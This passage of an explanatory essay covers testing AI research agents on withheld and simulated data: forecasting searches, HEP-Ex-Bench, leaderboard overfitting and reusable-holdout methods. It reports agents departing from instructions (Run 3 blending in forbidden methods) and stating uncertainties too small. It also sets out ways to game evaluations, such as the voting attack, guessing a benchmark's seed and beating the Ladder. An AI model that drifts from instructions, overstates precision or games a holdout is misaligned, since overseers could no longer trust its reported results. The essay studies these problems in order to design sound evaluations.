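Wei and colleagues tested how often this kind of error gets through. They built 150 deliberately flawed claims, including 42 in which the groups under comparison came mostly from different scanning sites. A simple rule accepted any claim that was significant in the right direction in both the original and the replication data. It accepted 28% of the flawed claims, and 98% of those it accepted had the site problem. CONFIRM rejected all 42 because it checks whether the groups differ in site, scanner or software in ways the analysis didn't adjust for. This check only works for measured confounders.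 For a causal claim, the frozen record should therefore also list the variables to adjust for and give the argument that they are sufficient, which the holdout cannot test.

### Three searches for a better forecast

Shin's study of growth forecasts is an example of the protocol in practice. The forecasts came from 23 participants in a regular European Central Bank survey. A simple average of such forecasts is known to be hard to beat. Diebold and Shin had earlier proposed a method called peLASSO, which drops some forecasters and makes the weights of the rest more equal. The method has two settings, which they had chosen with hindsight. The agent, Claude Code, had to find a rule for choosing the settings using only past data.

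The evaluator scored each script on 65 quarters, from late 2000 to the end of 2016, and the holdout covered the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025. As before, an error below 1 means the script did better than the simple average.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | 232 | 228 | 201 |
| Attempts that improved the score | 42 | 61 | 46 |
| Error on the search data | 0.858 | 0.510 | 0.808 |
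| Error on the holdout | 0.945 | 0.811 | 1.089 |
| p-value on the holdout | 0.177 | 0.127 | 0.852 |
| Error on the holdout without 2020 | 0.861 | 0.739 | 1.165 |
| p-value without 2020 | 0.234 | 0.108 | 0.755 |

Runs 1 and 2 passed if the criterion was a lower error than the simple average. They also beat the best methods from the earlier study, which scored 0.974. If the criterion was p < 0.05 in Shin's one-sided test, all three runs failed.

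The pandemic makes the holdout even less informative than its length suggests. The four quarters of 2020 account for about 87% of the simple average's total squared error, so the main comparison depends heavily on that one year. Shin reports the results with and without 2020. Anyone freezing a pass criterion would have to choose in advance whether to include 2020, although here the ranking is the same either way.

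The log shows how the searches drifted. Shin's instructions ruled out combining peLASSO with other methods, but they also told the agent to try "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas. In Run 3, the agent began with standard ways of choosing the two settings. By attempt 45 its error was 1.384 percentage points, already below the 1.400 peLASSO had reached with hindsight. Attempt 138 is logged as a blend of 80% peLASSO and 20% another method, and by the end the non-peLASSO part was 30%.

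This blend improved the search score but probably made the method worse. Shin later scored two earlier versions of Run 3 without the blend on the holdout, and their relative errors were 1.005 and 1.020, compared with 1.089 for the final version. But departing from the instructions did not always do harm. Run 2 moved further from peLASSO than Run 3 did, and its holdout error was 0.811. Its final script ranks the forecasters by recent accuracy, takes the median of the best ones and corrects for its own latest error. Without that correction, its holdout error would have been 0.990.

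Software can check whether an agent edited a forbidden file, but it cannot easily check whether a script still counts as "peLASSO", so somebody has to read the final script before the freeze and write the claim to match it. Run 2's holdout score is evidence for its ranking method, but it does not show whether the agent found a good way to tune peLASSO, which was the original question.

Run 3's failure is uncertain too. When Shin rebuilt the whole dataset from current sources, with revised growth figures, Run 3's holdout error fell from 1.089 to 0.962, while those of Runs 1 and 2 barely changed. I think Run 3 shows no evidence of an improvement, but it doesn't establish that the method is worse than an average.

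### Why effects shrink on the holdout

All three runs lost much of their advantage on the holdout. Run 1's gain over the simple average fell from 14% to 5.5%, and Run 2's from 49% to 19%. Some loss is normal even for real effects, because every estimate includes chance error and a search tends to select analyses in which that error happened to help. The holdout has its own chance errors, but they are unrelated to the ones the agent selected.

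In the hospital example, the 20 search hospitals carry as much information as about 803 independent records, so an observed correlation must reach about 0.069 to be significant. A true correlation of 0.05 can reach that threshold only if chance inflates the estimate.

| True correlation | Chance of significance in the search data | Average estimate when significant | Average estimate on the holdout |
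| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 81% | 0.112 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 29% | 0.091 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 5% | 0.082 (in either direction) | 0 |

The three kinds of finding look much alike in the search data. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the relative exaggeration always grows as power falls, and that when power is below 50%, the 95% confidence intervals of significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time. An agent that picks the largest of many significant estimates will exaggerate by more than the table indicates.

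In the replication project with 13 definitions of success, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats. Selection of positive results explains part of that drop, but the repeats also used different people and settings. A holdout from other hospitals or later years also has different people and settings, so the effect itself may be smaller there.

Agents do not always overfit this badly. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied agents that built machine-learning models and saw their scores on validation sets, but not the validation data itself. Most of these sets had 5,000 to 50,000 examples. The researchers condensed each agent's chosen method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent with only that prompt and the training data largely matched the original performance,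 so little of the gain can have come from quirks of the validation data. When the researchers instead gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

Shin's agent had only 65 quarters of data, so more shrinkage was to be expected. The comparison also suggests that, as a precaution, the agent should see scores but not the records behind them where the search allows it.

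### What a pass and a fail mean

Suppose custodians test 100 frozen findings once each, and 20 of the findings are true. With 52% power, 10.4 of the true findings pass on average. With a 2.5% false pass rate, 2 of the 80 false ones also pass. About 84% of the roughly 12 findings that pass are therefore true, but 9.6 of the 20 true findings fail.

A pass therefore raises the probability that a finding is true from 20% to 84%, while a fail lowers it only to 11%. In terms of odds, a pass multiplies them by 0.52 / 0.025, or about 21, and a fail multiplies them by 0.48 / 0.975, or about one half. The result depends strongly on how good the findings were to begin with:

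| True findings among the 100 | True among those that pass | True among those that fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 52% | 3% |
| 20 | 84% | 11% |
| 50 | 95% | 33% |

An agent that searches indiscriminately will produce findings closer to the top row, where a pass is little better than a coin toss.

Reporting only the results that pass the holdout test would again exaggerate effects, which is one reason to publish the failures too. When the true correlation is 0.10 and the test has 52% power, the holdout estimates that pass will average about 0.14.

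### Reporting a failure

"Failed" can mean that the holdout contradicts the claim or that it was too small to tell. Ning and colleagues give these cases separate verdicts, *refuted* and *inconclusive*. For the sodium claim, the smallest correlation of interest is 0.05. If the holdout estimate is 0.04 in the claimed direction, the 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.14. The result is inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and correlations above 0.05. If the estimate is −0.06, the interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.04, and the claim is refuted because the interval excludes every correlation of interest in the claimed direction.

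Inconclusive results can be common. Wei and colleagues retested 65 claims that CONFIRM had already confirmed on other data. Only 16 met the full standard again. Another 22 failed only because the holdout was too small for the required power, which anyone could have calculated before opening the data.

A useful report of a failure gives the frozen claim in its original wording, the search and holdout estimates side by side, an interval for the holdout estimate, and the number of attempts. Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried and which models they tested, and the same information helps here. Fafchamps and Labonne recommend putting the results from the first half of the data in an appendix, so that later studies can combine them with other evidence.

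After a claim fails, the researcher may look at the holdout to find out why. Suppose the sodium link held in eight hospitals and reversed in two that treat many kidney patients. The researcher excludes kidney patients, and the revised claim passes on the same ten hospitals. But the holdout suggested the exclusion, so the second test no longer uses unseen data. Repeated testing can also produce false passes even if nobody examines the holdout this closely. If an agent keeps replacing failed claims with new ones, and each false claim has an independent 2.5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one false pass in 20 tests is about 40%.

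In CONFIRM, a failed claim keeps its verdict, but the agent may propose revised analyses. The replication data that the claim failed on then count as search data, and every revision adds to the number of tests that the software corrects for. In one comparison, 70 revisions passed at that stage. Wei and colleagues then tested revisions on further data that the search had not used, and only 17% of them passed. A researcher who has no unused data left has to collect more, or use a method designed to allow several tests on one holdout.

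## Testing on simulated data with known answers

A result can hold up on new data and still be wrong. In September 2011, the OPERA team reported that neutrinos sent 730 km from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector in Italy seemed to travel about 20 parts per million faster than light. The measurement used more than 15,000 neutrinos. Two months later the team repeated it with much shorter pulses and, according to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011), reached the same conclusion from about 20 new neutrinos.

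*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports that a badly connected optical cable had delayed a clock signal by about 73 nanoseconds. Measuring the new neutrinos could not reveal the fault, because their timing depended on the same cable. For the same reason, testing on data from withheld hospitals cannot reveal a fault in software that all 30 hospitals use.

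The custodian can choose the true answer for simulated data, whereas nobody can look it up for real data. An *injected truth* is a value or relationship that someone builds into a dataset and hides from the analyst. If the analysis returns something else, it is wrong, even if repeated runs give the same result.

### How physicists hide answers from themselves

The idea grew out of *blind analysis*, in which physicists finish an analysis before they can see its result. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early case from the 1930s, when F. G. Dunnington measured the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in the apparatus, so Dunnington asked the machinist to pick an angle near 340° and measured it accurately only when everything else was ready to publish. In KTeV, a later experiment, software hid the result by adding a secret constant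 and possibly flipping its sign. The team could refine the analysis without knowing whether a change moved the answer towards the value they expected.

This keeps analysts from steering towards an expected value, but it can't show that the analysis finds the right one. Physicists test that by adding fake signals to the data. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) calls this *salting* and notes that believable fakes can be hard to make. In *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018), the team replaced some recorded events with artificial ones. In the region where dark matter would appear, 105 fakes survived the selection, alongside 401 real events. The analysts knew the procedure in advance, but not its random inputs, such as the number of fakes.

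The gravitational-wave observatory LIGO simulates signals by moving parts of the detector itself, which tests everything from the instrument to the final analysis (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016, *Validating gravitational-wave detections*). According to LIGO, a few scientists secretly injected a signal this way in September 2010. Hundreds of their colleagues studied it, estimated that noise would imitate it about once in 7,000 years, and approved a discovery paper before they opened an envelope and learned that the signal was simulated.

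The analysis had found the signal but appeared to have got the kind of stars involved and their position in the sky wrong. Both discrepancies came from the injection software, which used an outdated model and had a wrong sign for one detector, so the answer key for a test like this also needs checking.

### From one public dataset to many hidden ones

Novák, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HEP-Ex-Bench*, turned these practices into a test for analysis agents in November 2026. Two of its four tasks ask for properties of the Higgs boson: its mass and production rate in one, its width and production rate in the other. The remaining two ask for corrections to the detector's measurements of leptons (electrons and muons) and of jets (sprays of particles). The test works as follows:

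1. The builders simulate proton collisions in CMS, a detector at CERN, and assemble them into datasets. They vary the true values and the detector's behaviour, such as how far it misreads a particle's momentum.
2. The agent receives one public dataset, a simulation with standard detector settings, and a description of the task and the required output. It has web access and up to 7.5 hours.
3. The agent delivers a *pipeline*, a program that takes in a dataset and returns values with their uncertainties.
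4. The test software freezes the pipeline and runs it offline on the hidden datasets, which Novák and colleagues call *sealed worlds*. There are 40 for the Higgs mass, 30 for the width and 10 for the leptons. (For the jets, the paper gives 10 in one place and 32 in another.)
5. The software compares each result with the injected truth, and with an expert analysis of the same datasets that follows published CMS methods.

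Here the agent has to freeze a whole method, whereas the researcher in the hospital example freezes one claim about sodium. The method should return the Higgs mass used in each simulated dataset, such as 115 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists use for particle masses). A method that always returns the published 125 GeV will fail on most datasets. Some datasets contain no Higgs signal, to catch methods that always find one.

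### Scoring a value and its stated uncertainty

A measurement consists of a value and a statement of how far off it may be, so the score has to judge both. For each dataset, Novák and colleagues compute a penalty:

penalty = ln(σ/σ_ref) + (z² − 1)/2, where z = (x − t)/σ

Here x is the reported value, t is the true value injected into the data, σ is the pipeline's reported uncertainty, and σ_ref is the uncertainty of the expert analysis on the same dataset. The size of the error in units of σ is z, and ln is the natural logarithm.

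Suppose the pipeline is as precise as the expert analysis, so σ = σ_ref and the first term is zero. The penalty is then (1 − 1)/2 = 0 for an error of one stated uncertainty, (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 for an error of two, and (9 − 1)/2 = 4 for an error of three. An exactly correct estimate gets a bonus of 0.5. If the stated uncertainties are accurate, z² averages 1 and the average penalty is zero.

A pipeline can lower the first term by stating a smaller σ, but that raises z. The table shows the average outcome for a pipeline whose actual errors are as large as the expert's. The score is e^(−2 × penalty), before any other deductions:

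| Stated uncertainty | Average z² | Average penalty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third of the correct size | 9 | 2.90 | 0.3% |
| Half | 4 | 0.81 | 20% |
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Double | 0.25 | 0.32 | 53% |
| Triple | 0.11 | 0.65 | 27% |

The average penalty is lowest when the pipeline reports its actual uncertainty. Statisticians call a rule with this property *strictly proper*. Because of the factor of 2 in the exponent, a score of 50% means that the pipeline is as precise as the expert analysis would be with half the data, provided the uncertainties are accurate and nothing else is wrong.

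A pipeline can't avoid a penalty by crashing on difficult datasets. The software treats a missing result as a very vague guess, which carries a penalty of about 4.5 for the Higgs mass. It also makes smaller deductions for problems such as a statistical model that fits the data badly.

*FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier contest with a different scoring rule. Each entry had to give intervals that contained the true value 68.27% of the time, and the score combined their average width with a penalty for missing that target. With 100 datasets, a rate 18 percentage points too low hurt the score as much as making the intervals about 13 times wider, and a rate 18 points too high as much as making them about 7.5 times wider. The entrants knew that the true value never exceeded 3, so the leading entries cut off their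 intervals there, which made them narrower without missing the true value more often. In a real measurement nobody knows such a limit, so test designers should also hide the range of the injected true values, or at least make it wide.

### Errors too small to see in one dataset

Suppose a pipeline states an uncertainty of 0.4 GeV for the Higgs mass, and its estimates are on average 0.2 GeV too high. In one simulated dataset, an error of 0.2 GeV is half the stated uncertainty and looks like chance. Across 40 datasets, chance errors mostly cancel. The uncertainty of the average error falls to 0.4/√40, or about 0.063 GeV, so an average error of 0.2 GeV is 3.2 standard errors from zero.

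Novák and colleagues therefore add a term for shared bias to the average penalty:

shared-bias term = (z*² − 1)/(2N)

N is the number of datasets and z* is the average error divided by its own uncertainty. When the stated uncertainties differ, the average gives more weight to more precise results. In this example z*² averages 11, so the term adds 10/80 = 0.125. The bias also raises the ordinary penalties by 0.125 on average. The term and the higher ordinary penalties together lower the score to about 61%, compared with 78% from the ordinary penalties alone.

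Using many hidden datasets also makes it harder for a bad analysis to pass by luck. Novák and colleagues simulated seven kinds of bad analysis, including one that always reports 125 GeV and one that is overconfident. With a single hidden dataset, some of them beat the expert analysis up to 35% of the time. This fell to about 3% at most with ten datasets and less than 0.5% with twenty.

### What the agents got wrong

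Novák and colleagues tested eleven language models on four tasks. Each model attempted each task nine times, three times with each of three increasingly detailed prompts, for a total of 99 sessions per task. Averaged over the tasks, Gemini 4 Argon reached 60% of the expert analysis's score, GPT 6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. No model with openly available weights exceeded 10%. Only six sessions matched the expert analysis, all of them by Gemini 4 Argon on the jet task.

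Individual scores varied widely around the averages. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on the Higgs mass three times with the same prompt and settings, and its scores ranged from 8% to 89%. The more detailed prompts did not seem to help. An agent's score in a single session therefore depends mostly on luck.

The agents' most common fault was to state uncertainties that were too small. In many sessions, they claimed to be at least as precise as the expert analysis, but their results were further from the truth than their stated uncertainties allowed. This error matters well beyond physics. If an agent states half the correct uncertainty, a test at the 5% level will give a significant result about 33% of the time when there is no effect.

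Can the score itself be trusted? Novák and colleagues checked it with nine deliberately flawed submissions, most of them versions of the expert analysis with one thing changed. For the Higgs mass they obtained these scores, among others:

| Flaw | Score relative to the expert analysis |
| --- | --- |
| Uncertainties three times too large | 88% |
| Ignores part of the data | 76% |
| Uncertainties too small | 34% |
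| Skips the lepton calibration | 4% |
| Crashes on more than half of the datasets | 1% |
| Always reports a remembered value | less than 1% |

The 88% is surprising because the penalty formula alone would give 27%. The likely reason is that, on this task, the software recomputes the uncertainty from the statistical model the pipeline delivers. A false number in the report then matters only when the report is separately compared with the model, which penalises understatement but not overstatement.

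Some serious flaws lower the score only a little. In the lepton task, one submission counted a fifth of the failed detections as successes and still scored 69%, more than the best model's average over all tasks. The score is useful for ranking agents, but it would be a poor pass mark on its own. The detailed results did reveal the fabrication, with large errors in exactly the corrections that the submission had manipulated.

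### Public generator, private seed

Novák and colleagues hide both the datasets and the code that generates them. This makes the test hard to cheat, but outsiders cannot check how the datasets were made. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, publishes the generator and hides only its *seed*, the number that starts the random draws. Anyone can read how the 41 kinds of electrical engineering problem are generated, but nobody can reproduce the cases in a given round without the seed. The dark matter team's salting worked in much the same way.

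The seed must be too long to guess. If it were below a million, an agent could try every value until the generator's output matched the test data, and then learn the answer. Published results can also reveal a test case, so Trashchenkov releases only summary scores. Once a round's seed is public, the next round needs a new one.

Simulating a new dataset with a different random seed takes little effort, whereas collecting data from new patients may take years. If a researcher runs ten sessions and keeps the pipeline that scores best, testing that pipeline on new simulated datasets can give an unbiased score. Simulated cases can repeat, however. Trashchenkov drew eight cases of each kind, and for one kind, locating a fault in a network, only four of the eight were distinct.

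Publishing the generator lets others look for mistakes in it, but agents' answers can also reveal mistakes. In one fault-finding case, three different agents correctly named the same faulty section, but the benchmark marked them all wrong because the grading program had an off-by-one error. Trashchenkov's automatic checks had missed the error because the reference solution came from the same function as the grader. When every agent fails in the same way, someone should check the answer key by hand.

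### Planting several findings in one table

The agent in the hospital example has to find out which of 200 measurements matter. Fixed questions, such as asking a physics agent to measure the Higgs mass, do not test that search. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) presents OpenHypBench, which plants 351 relationships in 15 simulated tables, each with 53 to 65 columns and 1 to 10 million rows. The agent receives only a table and the name of the outcome, not the number of relationships to find. Some columns are decoys that correlate with real causes but have no effect on the outcome.

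The evaluator keeps the causal model that generated the table and uses it to run experiments that are impossible with a real holdout. If an agent proposes that a discount raises sales, the evaluator sets the discount to different values, regenerates everything that depends on it, and measures the change in sales. If heart failure caused both low sodium and readmission in a simulated hospital, the evaluator could raise every patient's sodium and see that readmissions stay the same.

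The best system found 51% of the planted relationships, and 47% of its distinct proposals held up in the experiments. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.49, and the next best method scored 0.35. In most failures, the system identified a relevant column but got the form of the relationship or the conditions wrong. With at least a million rows, chance has little effect, so many of the failed proposals would probably have passed a test on withheld rows.

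The hospitals could build such a test from their own records. Health researchers already do something similar, because treatments with precisely known effects are rare. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* describes a method that takes an outcome the treatment does not affect and creates an artificial effect by copying patients at high risk of that outcome into the treated group. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* used 160 such outcomes and created effects of 1.5, 2 and 4 by shifting the finished estimates. This is simpler but tests less, because the analysis code never processes altered data.

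For the readmission study, the data office could keep the real measurements, including their overlaps and gaps, and replace only the readmissions with simulated ones. Suppose it makes ten versions in which no measurement predicts readmission, and the agent reports a significant predictor in six of them. The 95% interval for the agent's false-positive rate is then 26% to 88%, far above the nominal 5%. Ten versions are therefore enough to reveal a bad search, but too few to measure its false-positive rate precisely.

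This tests the agent's way of working. It says nothing about whether sodium predicts readmission in real patients, which still takes a real holdout.

### Variations nobody thought to include

A simulated test can only contain problems that its builders know about. Benato and colleagues acknowledge that their contest had this limitation. It distorted the data in six ways, and entrants could reproduce all six with a script, so it covered "known unknowns" but no unexpected biases.

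The jet task shows how this can distort a comparison. In the sessions that beat the expert analysis, the corrections to the jets' energy were about as close to the truth as the expert's, but the stated uncertainties were about half as large. The expert's uncertainties were larger because they allowed for differences between simulation and reality, which the hidden datasets did not contain. The expert analysis lost points for this, although the larger uncertainties might be right for real collisions. Novák and colleagues propose adding datasets from other collision simulators, which would give analyses some credit for allowing for such differences.

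Using more simulators helps but doesn't remove the problem. *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (2021) studied classifiers trained to give the same answers on data from two simulators. The uncertainty looked small when estimated from those two, but could be much larger when estimated with a third simulator not used in training. A custodian should therefore keep at least one simulator away from the agent, and expect real data to differ from that simulator's output too.

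OPERA had also tested its analysis on 100 artificial datasets in which the neutrinos' arrival times were shifted by a known amount. The analysis recovered the shift to within about 0.3 nanoseconds on average. The statistical method worked, but the simulation did not include the badly connected cable, so the test could not reveal the timing error it caused, which was more than 200 times as large as that 0.3 nanoseconds. The team found the fault by measuring the cable's delay again, and ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, found no neutrinos faster than light.

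## Testing on the same holdout more than once

Unlike simulated holdouts, real ones are often hard to replace. When a frozen analysis fails, the researcher may have no other unused data and will want to try a revised version on the same records. *Adaptive reuse* means using earlier scores on a holdout to decide what to test on it next. It can ruin a holdout even if only the custodian ever sees the records, because every score contains a little information about them.

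### How 400 scores make a worthless rule look 69% accurate

Suppose a holdout contains 1,000 patients. An agent submits rules that predict whether each patient will return to hospital, and the custodian replies with each rule's accuracy. The rules are worthless because each one scrambles the digits of a patient's record and answers yes or no depending on the result, which amounts to flipping a coin.

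A random rule gets 500 of the 1,000 patients right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 15.8 patients. Its accuracy therefore averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.58 percentage points. The highest of 400 such scores is on average 2.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the best rule scores about 50 + 2.97 × 1.58 = 54.7%.

The agent can do much better by combining the rules:

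1. It inverts every rule that scored below 50%, swapping yes and no. A score of 49% becomes 51%.
2. The rules now exceed 50% by 0.80 standard deviations on average, because a normal variable lies √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations from its mean on average. That is 0.80 × 1.58 = 1.26 points, so each rule is right about a given patient with probability 0.5126.
3. All 400 rules vote on each patient. The number of correct votes averages 400 × 0.5126 = 205, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right when more than 200 votes are correct, and 200 is half a standard deviation below the average. This happens for about 69% of patients.

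The vote is right 50% of the time on new patients. For k rules and n patients, its apparent accuracy is Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that the false gain from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n). Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated the attack on 1,000 cases and reached about 80% accuracy within 1,000 submissions, close to the 79% the formula gives.

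A sensible-looking workflow can have an effect similar to submitting random rules. Dwork and colleagues simulated 10,000 search records and 10,000 holdout records with 10,000 variables, none of them related to the outcome. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the outcome was large enough in both sets and had the same sign, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%.

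### Dividing the error allowance

If someone fixes all the tests in advance, running many of them widens the margin of error only modestly. The probability that any of k fixed rules has a holdout accuracy more than ε away from its true accuracy is at most 2k·e^(−2ε²n). With 1,000 patients and 95% confidence, ε is 4.3 percentage points for one rule and 7.0 points for 400. This bound does not cover the voting rule, which was off by 19 points because the agent built it from the scores instead of fixing it in advance.

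The same counting works for some adaptive tests. Suppose the custodian answers only "pass" or "fail", and testing ends at the first pass. The agent reaches its fifth test only after four fails, so someone who knew how the agent works could have written down that test beforehand. The sequence is therefore effectively a fixed list. For up to 20 tests, the custodian can use a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each, which limits the chance of any false pass in the claimed direction to 2.5%, compared with about 40% without the correction.

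Correcting for repeated tests reduces statistical power. With ten withheld hospitals, a true correlation of 0.10 passes a single test 52% of the time. That falls to 28% if the custodian corrects for five tests and to 15% for twenty.

Continuing after a pass requires a stricter threshold, because the next test can then depend on which earlier test passed. With up to 20 tests and a stop at the third pass, there are 1,350 possible combinations of a test and the answers before it, so the safe threshold is 0.05/1,350, or about 0.00004. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting in SparseValidate, a method that can answer many yes-or-no questions about a holdout as long as one of the two answers stays rare. Printing the p-value to four decimal places would create thousands of possible answers per test, and the corrected threshold would be too small to be practical.

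### Fresh data for every round

The custodian can also divide the holdout into parts and open one per round. After a failure, the researcher may study the opened part in full, since they can't learn about chance patterns in the next part from it. But the data needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

If two rounds use five different hospitals each and split the error allowance equally, a true correlation of 0.10 passes a given round about 21% of the time. If both rounds use all ten hospitals and the custodian says only "pass" or "fail", it passes 41% of the time. Splitting the hospitals is therefore worth the lower chance of detecting a real correlation mainly when the researcher needs to see why an analysis failed.

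A compromise is to split the holdout, using one part for repeated scoring and saving the other for the end. Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests, ranks entrants on a public leaderboard during the contest and decides the winner on different cases. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) likewise recommends that the final evaluation use only cases on which nobody has received a score.

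### The Ladder: releasing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder mechanism* for contests in which entrants submit again and again. The custodian chooses a margin, such as one percentage point, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute its accuracy on the holdout.
2. If the accuracy exceeds the best released score by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and release it as the new best.
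3. Otherwise, repeat the old best score.

Suppose the best released score is 62%. Rules that score 62.6% and 40% both get the reply "62%", while a rule that scores 63.4% gets "63%". The agent learns only whether a rule was a clear improvement, not how far it fell short.

This blocks the voting attack, which requires knowing whether each rule scored above or below half. Among 400 random rules, the number that beat all earlier ones averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/400, or about 6.6, so the Ladder reveals only a handful of scores. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 4,000 hidden answers. The accuracy reported by Kaggle's usual scoring soon became strongly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance for that many random rules. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, the top ten hardly changed.

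There is also a proof that the Ladder keeps the error of the best released score to at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where n is the number of holdout cases and k is the number of submissions, whatever strategy the entrant follows. The bound grows slowly with k, which appears only inside the logarithm, but halving the bound takes about eight times as much data. For 1,000 cases and 400 submissions, the bound at 95% confidence is about 35 percentage points even with the best margin, so the evidence that the Ladder performs well at this size comes from experiments, not the theorem.

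A randomised version, from *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), needs somewhat less data. Its error is on the order of 1/n^0.4, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data.

A fixed margin is safer than one set automatically, but it can be hard to choose. Blum and Hardt offer a variant that sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new rule and the best one. Zheng broke this variant by starting with half yes and half no answers and swapping one yes with one no each time. Each swap changes the answers for only two patients, so the standard error is tiny and even a gain of two patients counts as a clear improvement.

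### Thresholdout

The Ladder reports only the best score so far. *Thresholdout*, which Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, answers every question until its budget runs out. Each question must ask for an average over records of some number between 0 and 1, such as the share of patients a rule classifies correctly. The custodian needs five inputs:

- the search data, which Dwork and colleagues call the training set
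- the holdout
- a threshold T, the largest difference between the two that the custodian will ignore
- a noise level σ
- a budget B, the number of times the holdout may correct the agent

The random noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has a sharp peak there. The algorithm works like this:

1. Add noise of scale 2σ to T.
2. For each question, compute the average on the search data and on the holdout.
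3. Add fresh noise of scale 4σ to the threshold from step 1, and compare the result with the difference between the two averages.
4. If the difference is no larger than the noisy threshold, return the average from the search data. The budget stays the same.
5. If the difference is larger, return the holdout average plus noise of scale σ. Reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for T.
6. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

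Here is one question on each branch, with T = 0.04, σ = 0.002 and a budget of 10:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the search data | 71% | 78% |
| Accuracy on the holdout | 70% | 69% |
| Difference | 1 point | 9 points |
| Threshold after noise | 3.8 points | 4.7 points |
| Answer to the agent | 71% | 69.2% |
| Budget left | 10 | 9 |

The agent learns only that its figure for rule A was about right. For rule B, it learns that it has overfitted, and it gets a corrected figure with a little noise added. The noise hides the influence of any single record, so the agent cannot tune a rule to the peculiarities of individual patients. This idea comes from *differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics without exposing the people in them.

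With high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out lies within a chosen tolerance of the true value in the wider population, however cleverly the agent uses earlier answers. The total number of questions can even be exponential in the size of the holdout, because answers that merely confirm the search data reveal little about the holdout. The budget limits the number of corrections instead, and Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that this number grows roughly as the square of the holdout's size, so doubling the holdout allows about four times as many.

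*Climbing a shaky ladder* reports that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no computationally efficient method can stay even mildly accurate on more than about n² adaptively chosen questions, where n is the number of records in the holdout. This limit doesn't apply to the Ladder, because it doesn't estimate the accuracy of every submission. For 1,000 records, n² is a million questions, far more than most projects will ask, so small projects run into a different problem first.

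### Why small datasets can't afford the guarantee

The formulas contain large constants. Suppose a custodian wants to answer 100 questions to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence and at most 10 corrections. Dwork and colleagues' theorem then requires about 13.8 million holdout records. A fresh sample for each question would need only 415 records, or 41,500 in total.

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) found in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* that this weakness is general. Even after they tightened the guarantees for methods of this kind, fresh samples did better unless both the dataset and the number of rounds were large. This is partly because the proofs must cover analysts who try to overfit, and few do.

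Their alternative, *Guess and Check*, sets aside a holdout and asks the analyst for an estimate and a margin of error. If the holdout supports the guess, the analyst gets it back unchanged. If not, the analyst receives a corrected value, and later guesses are checked more strictly. An analyst who mostly guesses well can keep using the same holdout for a long time. In simulations, the method improved on the worst-case guarantees by orders of magnitude and beat using fresh samples, even with modest sample sizes.

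Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in their proof for direct use either. In their simulation with 10,000 holdout records, they used a threshold of 0.04 and much less data than the theorem requires, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63%. A custodian could do the same, but would be relying on simulations instead of a guarantee. The theorem also assumes that records are independent, but records of patients from the same hospital are not. For ten withheld hospitals, a few pass-or-fail tests with the error allowance divided among them are simpler and easier to defend.

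### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Machine-learning researchers have reused test sets for decades despite the rule against it, and this has done surprisingly little harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Other researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used collections of labelled images. Models were less accurate on the new images, but their ranking generally stayed the same.

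*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that rankings of models replicate well from one dataset to another, but their accuracies do not. Stable rankings are enough for choosing the better of two image classifiers, but not for establishing that sodium predicts readmission, which depends on the value of the correlation and whether it differs from zero.

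Why has reuse done so little harm? There are several explanations, and they are compatible:

- Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 100 of them is less like testing 100 independent ideas.
- Many benchmarks have more than two possible answers. Feldman and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that this reduces the bias an attacker can create. Readmission has only two answers, so it gets no such protection.
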